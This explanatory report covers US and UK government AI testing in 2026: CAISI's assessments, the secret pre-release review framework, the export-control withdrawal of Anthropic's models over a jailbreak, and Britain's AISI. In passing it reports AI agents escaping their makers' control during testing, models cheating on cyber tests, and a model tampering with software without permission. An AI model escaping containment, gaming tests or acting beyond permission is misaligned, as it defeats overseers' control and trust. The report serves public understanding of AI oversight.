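CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body. The Biden administration founded CAISI as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes an executive order that told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which fits the latest name.

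CAISI's testing did not change as much as its name did. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* lists its tasks as testing American companies' models under voluntary agreements, testing foreign models and, in theory, coordinating federal agencies on AI risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does describe an apparent shift in the emphasis of federal policy from safety, such as aligning AI with human values, to security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks. No law sets out CAISI's tasks, and no company or agency has to act on its findings.

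CAISI's regular yearly allocation is $10 million, the budget figure in an Associated Press story that ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer puts the budget at about $15 million because it adds half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which CAISI is spreading over two years. CAISI has about 30 staff, according to Gold in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, a CNN report from August 2026. Its British counterpart, AISI, has roughly three times as many people and a budget of $80 million to $90 million, going by the ratios that ABC News and Transformer give.

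### What the published assessments told readers

CAISI's main public assessments since 2025 have covered Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. By May 2026, CAISI had judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the American frontier, but found it cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

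CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the best idea of what a reader could learn. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI concluded that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, and about level overall with a model that OpenAI had released the previous December. The report set its scores beside those of American models:

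| Test (score in percent) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: attacking known browser flaws (public test) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing software faults (public test) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting software in another language (private test) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

For ExploitBench, CAISI gave each model 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The score is the percentage of possible attack milestones the model reached. The American models ran with some of their safeguards off, so ordinary users would not get the same results from them.

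GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on the public software test and by 36 on the private one. The gap may be smaller on the public test because models learn the answers to public tests during training. The comparison does not prove this, because the two tests also use different tasks and high scores on the public test leave less room for a gap. It still shows why a buyer should want results from a test that the developer has never seen.

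CAISI's findings on safeguards were probably more useful, because Z.ai had published none of its own. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking, but none of ten longer tasks that required it to build a working attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models tested, although CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. People who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards anyway.

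These findings could be useful to criminals as well as to companies choosing a model. CAISI limited the risk by publishing the scores but withholding several of the tests, including the biology questions and the malicious requests.

### The deleted announcement and the June request

The White House began intervening in CAISI's work before it stopped the reports. In April 2026, it removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job, according to Transformer. His replacement resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then.

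On 5 May, CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that gave it early access to their models. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Gold reports that CAISI deleted the announcement a few days later because the White House said it would conflict with a planned executive order. There is no evidence that the deletion cancelled the agreements.

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. By the following week, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to the *Wall Street Journal* story in the *Hindustan Times*. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's power. Gold adds that the White House told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and kept it out of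 meetings between agencies.

CAISI kept testing models internally after the request, so the government could still learn about hazards. There had been no steady flow of public findings about American models before the request, either. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

The halt was also incomplete. NIST released its *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July, about five weeks after the request. Later that month, CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that, after testers gave it a way in, the model completed a 32-step attack on a deliberately vulnerable simulated network in one of ten attempts. The Decoder's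 *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that the model's safeguards did not block the hacking tasks. Judging by ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* (2026), the findings were public a few days before Moonshot planned to release the model for download.

No official seems to have explained why these two reports could be published. Both were about Chinese models, so they revealed little about unreleased American ones, and both found the Chinese models were behind. Either fact might have made them acceptable to the White House.

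### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a new testing scheme, in consultation with White House officials and NIST. The text in the Federal Register provides for these steps:

1. The agencies develop classified benchmarks for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
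2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
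4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that will get early access, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.

Every step that involves a developer is voluntary. The section also states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for new models.

The 30-day period in the third step ends when the partners get the model, although news reports often describe it as ending at public release. If a developer plans to give partners the model on 31 March, the government could have it from 1 March. The order does not specify how long partners may then have the model before the public does, so the whole process could last much longer than 30 days.

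The order does not name CAISI. NIST helps design the scheme, but the NSA's director does not have to consult it about a particular model. The civilian testers could therefore have no say in whether a model needs review, even though they may have tested more models than anyone else in the government.

The ban on licensing is also limited. It prevents officials from using section 3 to require a licence, but does not limit their powers under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to make Anthropic withdraw two models. According to Gold, the White House also asked OpenAI that month to release its most advanced model only to government-approved partners. Lee (2026) argued in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the United States had begun to license models in practice. A company that has just seen the government make a competitor withdraw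 its models may not feel free to decline a voluntary review.

The scheme has no remedy when a company declines. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. Semafor, citing Politico, reported that the review would cover only the top models from American developers and exempt cheaper ones. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the review as limited to models whose makers keep the code private. If both accounts are right, the review would not cover GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

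### Hazards the benchmarks leave out

The benchmarks in section 3 measure only cyber capabilities. The section does not mention biological or chemical weapons, or loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its instructions and people cannot easily stop it. A model that was very good at helping someone grow a dangerous virus would never become a covered model if its hacking skills were modest.

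Cyber benchmarks provide some evidence about loss of control, because an AI agent needs hacking skills to break out of a secure test environment, as an OpenAI system did in July 2026. But two models with the same skills may differ in how readily they ignore their instructions. A benchmark in which the model is instructed to attack a network cannot measure that difference.

CAISI still works on these other hazards. In October 2026, the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI. The answers, such as how to synthesise a particular protein, have both harmless and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that about 30 frontier models generally answered half of the questions accurately, and the best answered about 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful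 use. Also in October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued voluntary guidance for companies whose AI agents escape control during testing.

The government monitors AI models, but no public rule requires it to. The 2024 memorandum had directed CAISI to test for biological, chemical and autonomy risks, but President Trump cancelled that memorandum three days after signing the new order. CAISI's agreements with developers remain, and a classified annex may impose other requirements. A budget cut or another instruction from the White House could end CAISI's chemistry and biology tests, and no other agency would have a known duty to take over.

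Control of AI agents depends even more on the companies. In September, after several reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. ABC News noted in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. thezvi, in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, quotes Representative Lori Trahan's complaint that no federal agency has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic shows that some authority exists, but export law is an indirect way to deal with a dangerous model.

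### The framework stays secret

The agencies finished the framework for voluntary reviews at the start of August. On 4 August, White House staff went through it with invited companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The White House did not plan to publish it and would show the details only to participating companies, leaving other AI developers, researchers and American allies to guess at its contents.

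The order did not require this secrecy. It classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and it allows officials to share the benchmark assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*, an Italian account from September, also describes the benchmarks as classified and the framework as unclassified. In TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, a White House spokesperson did not dispute that unclassified material was being withheld, saying "that doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

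The testing framework affects who may use some of the world's most powerful software, but CBS News (2026) found it still unpublished on 10 September. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

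On 7 August the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group that often challenges the executive branch in court, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, and on 1 September it sued. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) names as defendants ONCD (Cairncross's office), the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. It asks the court to order a search by 15 September and the release of all non-exempt records by 30 September.

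The group then narrowed its request to four subjects: the framework itself, the terms for companies that join the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws, the identity of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both schemes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September. On 30 October, the government refused to release anything.

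It had found 30 records, with 60 pages in total, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list of withheld records that the government gave the group:

| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cyber information; privileged internal communications |
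| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Privileged internal communications |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The national security exemption applies only to properly classified material, so either officials had classified the framework by October or the earlier descriptions of it as unclassified were wrong. In its letter, the government said that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security" and that it could not separate any part for release. Some passages may carry that risk, but it is hard to believe that all seven pages do, since they must include basic matters such as how a company joins.

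The reason for withholding the partners' names is easier to accept. The government said it had derived the names from customer lists that AI companies had submitted in confidence. A list of organisations with early access to a powerful model might also be useful to attackers who wanted that access.

The refusal still revealed some information. The first message about partners dates from 25 June, so the government was approving them more than a month before it finished the framework. The only record it produced on legal authority was a draft executive order, and it listed no record of the terms for joining the clearinghouse.

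Allen, writing for Protect Democracy, says that the administration created the process without any legal authority. That probably goes too far, because officials need little authority to accept a model that a company offers them. The objection would be much stronger if companies could not realistically refuse, and the messages and the framework are the documents most likely to show whether they can. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by early November.

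### The case for secrecy

Tests lose their value once developers know them. Max Fenkell, Scale AI's head of policy, told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests and "overfit" to them, which means they do well on the test without gaining the general ability it should measure. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST now has a separate testing programme that grades models on private data. Overfitting is a strong reason to withhold the questions and answers, but not the scores. CAISI published GLM-5.2's results from private tests without revealing the tests.

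Test results can also help attackers. As with the biology scores, this matters little once people can try the model themselves. But while a model is unreleased, the developer may still be able to repair a weak safeguard before anyone can exploit it. CAISI would have good reason to withhold results that reveal the weakness until the repair or the release, whichever came first. Foreign governments might also learn from early results what the next generation of American models can do and how closely the NSA can measure it.

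Early access also lets defenders repair their systems before attackers get the model, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing. Semafor's columnist argues that the framework is really meant to give the government a head start in cyber defence and attack, which it would want to keep private anyway, and was never meant to certify that models are safe. On this view, there is also not much to hide yet because the science of testing is so immature.

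If so, the public should know, because people may assume that a model has passed a safety test when the government has only had an early look at its hacking skills. The head start in attack also gives outsiders a reason to want to see the rules, since the NSA has an interest in keeping some flaws secret and an early look at a model helps defenders only if someone tells them what was found.

### Publishing the process and classifying the tests

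Critics of the framework mostly accept that the tests should stay secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls security review before release reasonable in principle and proposes that the government publish the rules around it, as it does for export control. For decades the government has published technical limits, such as encryption key length, above which a product needs a licence, while keeping its assessment methods classified. This let companies work out their obligations without seeing classified information.

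De Mooy would have the government publish the following:

- the kinds of capability that bring a model under review, and the standard of evidence;
- a maximum length for the review, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power;
- a fixed set of possible outcomes, from approval to restriction, with written reasons for each decision;
- the criteria for choosing trusted partners;
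- yearly figures for the number of models reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended.

She would also let developers appeal, and would require prompt public notice if a review led to a restriction.

Publishing the criteria for partners seems the easiest of these to defend. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with access in early August, and nobody outside knew how the government had chosen them. Published criteria would let a hospital or a small software firm apply and make favouritism harder to hide, without identifying anyone's customers. Publishing time limits is equally harmless, since an attacker gains nothing from knowing that a review lasts 30 days.

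Thresholds are harder. An engineer can measure an encryption key before selling the product, but a developer may not know how well a model can hack until it has been trained. Governments have often used the amount of computing in training as a substitute, because developers know it in advance. De Mooy concedes that it is a poor measure of risk, since developers can stay just under a limit and more efficient training lowers the computing a dangerous model needs. She suggests using a public computing threshold to warn developers that a review is likely, then classified tests to make the final decision. A general description of a capability, such as breaking into a well-defended company network without help, would reveal almost nothing to attackers but still let developers know what to expect.

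If the government announced that it had restricted a model, the announcement would reveal that the model was dangerous and show thieves which company to target. But a large developer can hardly cancel a launch in secret, and customers who depend on the model need to know why it was withdrawn. The government could issue a notice that cites a cyber risk and omits the details.

Ending a review automatically has a drawback that De Mooy does not discuss. If testers found signs of a serious danger on day 29, they might have to let the release go ahead or use a legal power that does not fit the case. But without some limit, officials could delay a product indefinitely without giving a reason. Letting them extend a review briefly, with written reasons, would reduce both problems.

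### CAISI in late 2026

CAISI had apparently not resumed its model assessments by early December. ABC News reported on 8 November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. CAISI's July report on Kimi K3 seems to be its latest assessment of a particular model.

It has continued to publish guidance. The October document on escaped agents even advises companies to share incident details with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people with tasks. Such documents can improve other people's tests, but they give a hospital or bank no information about the model it is about to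 buy.

ABC News also reported, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously, that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. An informal arrangement makes this harder to detect, because there may be no record of who asked for a change.

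Others think the move could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Recent events partly support this. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's models days before the government forced them off the market in June, but Transformer found that its results had little effect on the decision, which depended on who had influence with the president. Being closer to those people might get CAISI's findings read, but it would also make CAISI more dependent on the same people who stopped its reports.

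Some officials would prefer to route the testing through the NSA, according to Gold. Others reply that only CAISI has the right staff, and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work. Moving the tests there would also make it less likely that anyone published the results.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that a House committee took up in late June, would write CAISI's role into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. A broader draft bill would authorise $100 million. Transformer argues that a role in law would help protect CAISI from a hostile administration. A duty to publish would matter at least as much for public oversight, because a better-funded CAISI could still report only to the White House.

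## The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

Federal agencies were still writing their framework for voluntary reviews when the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. The government had learned of a way around the safeguards on one of the models from an unpublished report by Amazon researchers. The department's order did not describe the danger.

Anthropic released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model that, like the earlier Mythos Preview, is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few Project Glasswing partners could use it.

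### The order of events

Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, pieced together the first days from interviews with people on several sides. Their account, Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's dated statements give this sequence, in Washington time:

- On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards.
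- On 12 June, at about 1 pm, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm, and by about 10 pm users had lost access.
- On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again.
- On 30 June, the department lifted the control on both models.
- On 1 July, Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5.

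The control therefore lasted 18 days, and the public was without Fable 5 for 19.

The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gives the signing date as 2 June and the publication date as 5 June, a week before Lutnick's letter. The government had therefore just created a voluntary way to review models when it used a compulsory one. Gold wrongly places the control before the order, which would make the order look like a response to the shutdown.

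### How an export control can take a model offline

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, can send a single company a confidential "is informed" letter telling it that it needs a licence to export something. The letter to Anthropic required a licence before any "foreign person", wherever located, could use either model, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It threatened criminal and civil penalties.

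The requirement applied inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports", which treats revealing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country. If the letter had covered only users abroad, Anthropic might have blocked foreign connections and kept serving American customers. Instead it had to know the nationality of every user, including its own employees. It had no reliable way to check, so it shut the models down for everyone.

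The department's power to do this is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology. Someone who sends a prompt to Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers that make it work. The bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The department could reply that foreign companies can train their own models on a large number of Fable's answers, but under the same rules a mere possibility of access is not a release. The letter also relied on a regulation about military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but restricted foreign nationals of every country. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before the department lifted the control.

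The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications. Skipping their review lets the government act within hours, which could be vital in a real emergency, but it also excludes officials who might have asked to see the evidence.

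### What the public learned about the hazard

The first description came from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the evening of the shutdown. It said the government had given only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws, and it had turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process "grounded in technical facts", but that the directive had not followed such a process.

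Officials gave their side over the next few days, mostly anonymously. They told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and should have fixed the problem or paused access. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to do either, according to Fortune (2026). These complaints are about how Anthropic behaved and do not describe what an attacker could have done with Fable 5.

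On 15 June, Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) revealed that Lutnick had expressed concern in his letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models. The letter did not explain for what purpose. When the department lifted the control, Lutnick wrote only that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

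The fullest technical account is Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June. It disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had left out. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models tested on the exploit could reproduce it.

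### Was the hazard serious?

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the report, but Katie Moussouris, an outside expert on vulnerability disclosure who read it, agreed with the company. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not a randomly chosen reviewer. More than 80 security executives and experts also signed an open letter against the control, but the letter is weaker evidence about the report itself, because Moussouris described the signatories as convinced that the control was wrong "whatever the paper says".

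Amazon's role counts somewhat in the government's favour. The company had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate. But Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, and the department restricted only Anthropic's.

An official explained the difference to Axios by saying that other models did not reach Mythos's level. This is the government's best argument. A small flaw in the safeguards of a very capable model could matter more than the same flaw in a less capable one, because attackers might exploit it further. Anthropic's comparison shows that the Amazon method produced nothing special, but not what a better method would have produced. Anthropic replied that thousands of hours of testing had found no "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, but conceded that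 somebody would probably find one eventually. If a narrow jailbreak was enough to justify withdrawal, few models could stay on sale.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason. Herrera and Nolan relay a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. Security officials had lost trust in Anthropic after it added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 with access to Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Other reports named the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

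Politics may also have motivated the control. Anthropic had fought the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and Senator Mark Warner questioned whether "objective national security concerns" were behind the control, according to CyberScoop. Sacks denied a connection with the Pentagon dispute. Sharing the evidence with an outside expert may also have hurt Anthropic. Fortune (2026) cites an unnamed source who suggested that consulting Moussouris had inflamed the White House, where officials saw her as a "radical Democrat". If that is right, developers have a reason to avoid independent review of a hazard when it is most needed.

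### CAISI's tests and their influence

The government had examined Fable 5 before its release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had approved it, while an Axios source said only that they had not objected.

Transformer reported that CAISI's own tests, apparently run days before the shutdown, had little influence on the decision. However, Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. He did not say what CAISI had concluded.

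The only public account of CAISI's view comes from Anthropic, which wrote on 30 June that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This makes it harder to believe that CAISI's findings drove the decision, though the control may still have been justified, since strong safeguards can have a vulnerability. CAISI could have cleared this up by publishing the date and conclusion of its tests, but the White House had just told it to stop publishing assessments.

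The Commerce Department employed both the people who could test the model and the people who could restrict it, so it had the means to avoid an oversight gap. There is no public evidence that it had the two groups work together.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's experience that month was much less disruptive. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners, citing security concerns. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave the model to around 20 organisations (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*).

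CAISI did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The company released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Because the restriction came before the launch, nobody lost a service they were already using.

OpenAI described the limit as a government request that should not become the long-term default. A White House official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted". That may be legally correct, but Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route.

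The public learned even less about the hazard from the GPT-5.6 case than from the Fable 5 dispute, which at least led Anthropic to publish its side. Nobody outside the government and OpenAI could tell whether testers had found a weakness in GPT-5.6 or officials simply wanted more time.

### The letters from Congress

On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for the facts behind the control. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), they requested the technical evaluations and asked whether other public models had the same ability. They wanted an answer by 26 June and offered to hold a classified meeting if necessary.

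Five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials on 3 August. The text, released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), accepts that the administration may have had real security concerns but objects to opaque and unpredictable decisions. The senators asked nine questions, including these:

- how officials decide that a model is dangerous enough to restrict, and under what legal powers;
- which agencies evaluate the risk and which make the decision;
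- how officials tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability;
- how a company can challenge a decision;
- how officials record changes they ask a company to make, including informal requests.

They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary". This format would have suited the dispute well, because most of the questions are about procedure and any sensitive evidence could have gone in the annex. The administration does not appear to have published a reply.

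The senators also warned that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models, noting that shares in one Chinese AI company roughly doubled after the shutdown. A share price can rise for many reasons, so this is weak evidence, but the worry about reliability is reasonable.

### What outsiders could not judge

Customers could not tell whether the product they had lost was dangerous. If only Fable 5 had the weakness, they needed to switch to another model and perhaps check their earlier work. If other models shared it, switching would not make them safer. They also did not know how long a suspension to plan for. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that companies might be using the models without realising it, through software that automatically chose the newest one.

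Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon method in more than 99 percent of cases, but the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Without the report, users cannot judge whether the extra safety is worth the inconvenience.

Foreign governments had a harder problem, because the control applied equally to allies and adversaries. An ally could not tell whether the US government feared a technical flaw, a leak through a foreign partner or foreign users in general, and each would call for a different response. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating to restore Mythos 5 to its international partners, who wanted to use it to find flaws in their own systems.

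Researchers had Anthropic's comparison with other models, but not the prompts or the full results, so they could not repeat Amazon's experiment or test whether someone could extend it. This left the main factual dispute, whether a minor bypass could lead to a major one, to people with a stake in the answer.

### What publishing the evidence might have cost

The exact prompts were worth protecting, though perhaps less than expected. Nobody could use the method against either model while both were offline, but publishing it then could still have helped people attack other companies' models or prepare for Fable 5's return. After 30 June the new filter stopped the original method, but a detailed report might have helped someone design a variation.

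Commerce could have published a summary at much less risk, saying how many flaws the model found, whether they were already known, and whether CAISI had reproduced the result with weaker models. Anthropic published most of this on 30 June with no obvious benefit to attackers. It also proposed scoring jailbreaks on four points: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily others can discover them. If Commerce had published such scores on 12 June, customers and allies would have had some idea of the danger without learning the method.

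The concern about foreign military intelligence is the hardest part to assess. If the NSA had evidence that a foreign service was getting access to Mythos, publishing that evidence might have exposed an informant or an intercepted message, which would justify keeping it in a classified annex. Lutnick could still have said publicly that he was worried about who was using the models as well as about the jailbreak. Anthropic's customers would then have known that a better filter might not be enough to restore access.

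## Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests many of the same American models as CAISI and works closely with part of an intelligence agency, but it publishes much of what it finds. In December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a well-defended test network. The United States classifies its own tests of this kind. But AISI depends on American companies for most of the models it tests, and in September the White House reportedly asked two of them not to share new models with Britain until US agencies had tested them.

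### A tester without a regulator's powers

The British government launched AISI in November 2023 at its international AI summit at Bletchley Park. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gave AISI the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The paper put both safety and security in AISI's scope, and argued that only governments can run tests related to national security because these tests require very sensitive knowledge.

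AISI cannot make a developer hand over a model or delay a release. According to its founding paper, the institute is not a regulator, takes no responsibility for release decisions and will not certify any model as safe. Developers give it early access voluntarily, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that compulsory access would need new legislation. Developers benefit from giving access because AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities while testing models before release.

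### The new name and the narrower remit

AISI says it changed its name from "Safety" to "Security" on 14 February 2025. The government announced that the renamed institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed its work, because AISI had studied bias in its first months. In one experiment, it asked a language model to suggest a career for a teenager interested in French and history. The model recommended becoming a diplomat 93 percent of the time if the parents were affluent and 13 percent of the time if they were not. No post on AISI's blog since the name change mentions bias in its title.

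AISI has kept studying accidents despite its new name. It still tests whether models act against their users' intentions and does some research on wider social effects, such as how AI persuades people.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, argues that the new names in Britain and the United States are signs of a broader shift, in which a small circle of security officials is starting to settle questions about AI that used to be open to public debate. This argument fits the American events of June 2026 better than it fits AISI, which lost part of its remit but kept publishing.

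### Links with GCHQ

AISI's main partner on security is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on defending their computers. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to a 2026 open letter from UK ministers to business leaders. GCHQ has much the same conflict of interest as the NSA, because it both spies on foreign computers and helps protect British ones.

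AISI belongs to a civilian department and publishes under its own name. It wrote *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* with the NCSC, and in 2025 the two studied whether disclosure practices for software flaws would also work for weaknesses in AI safeguards. The NCSC has also reviewed one of AISI's test networks and helped AISI improve its own security. Outsiders cannot see how much influence GCHQ has over what AISI leaves out of its reports.

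### What AISI publishes, shares and withholds

AISI set out its policy in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (February 2024). It aims to publish a selection of its results, but not proprietary, sensitive or national security information. It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests. Developers get feedback on their own models, but AISI does not guarantee that it is accurate. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, developers receive the findings before release so that they can strengthen their safeguards.

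This policy gives AISI a lot of discretion. Almost any bad result could count as "sensitive", and the policy does not commit AISI to revealing how many results it withholds. AISI also needs the developers' goodwill, which gives it a reason to avoid embarrassing them.

AISI has still published findings that embarrass AI companies. It put about 40 posts on its blog between February and October 2026. One introduced an automated way of getting around the best-defended safeguards, and another reported that models had cheated in every one of its cyber tests. On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, tampered with other people's software without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The posts don't show what share of its unwelcome findings AISI publishes.

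### The Zero Energy test

The December report is about Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps. The work took five months, and the NCSC reviewed the design without finding a complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

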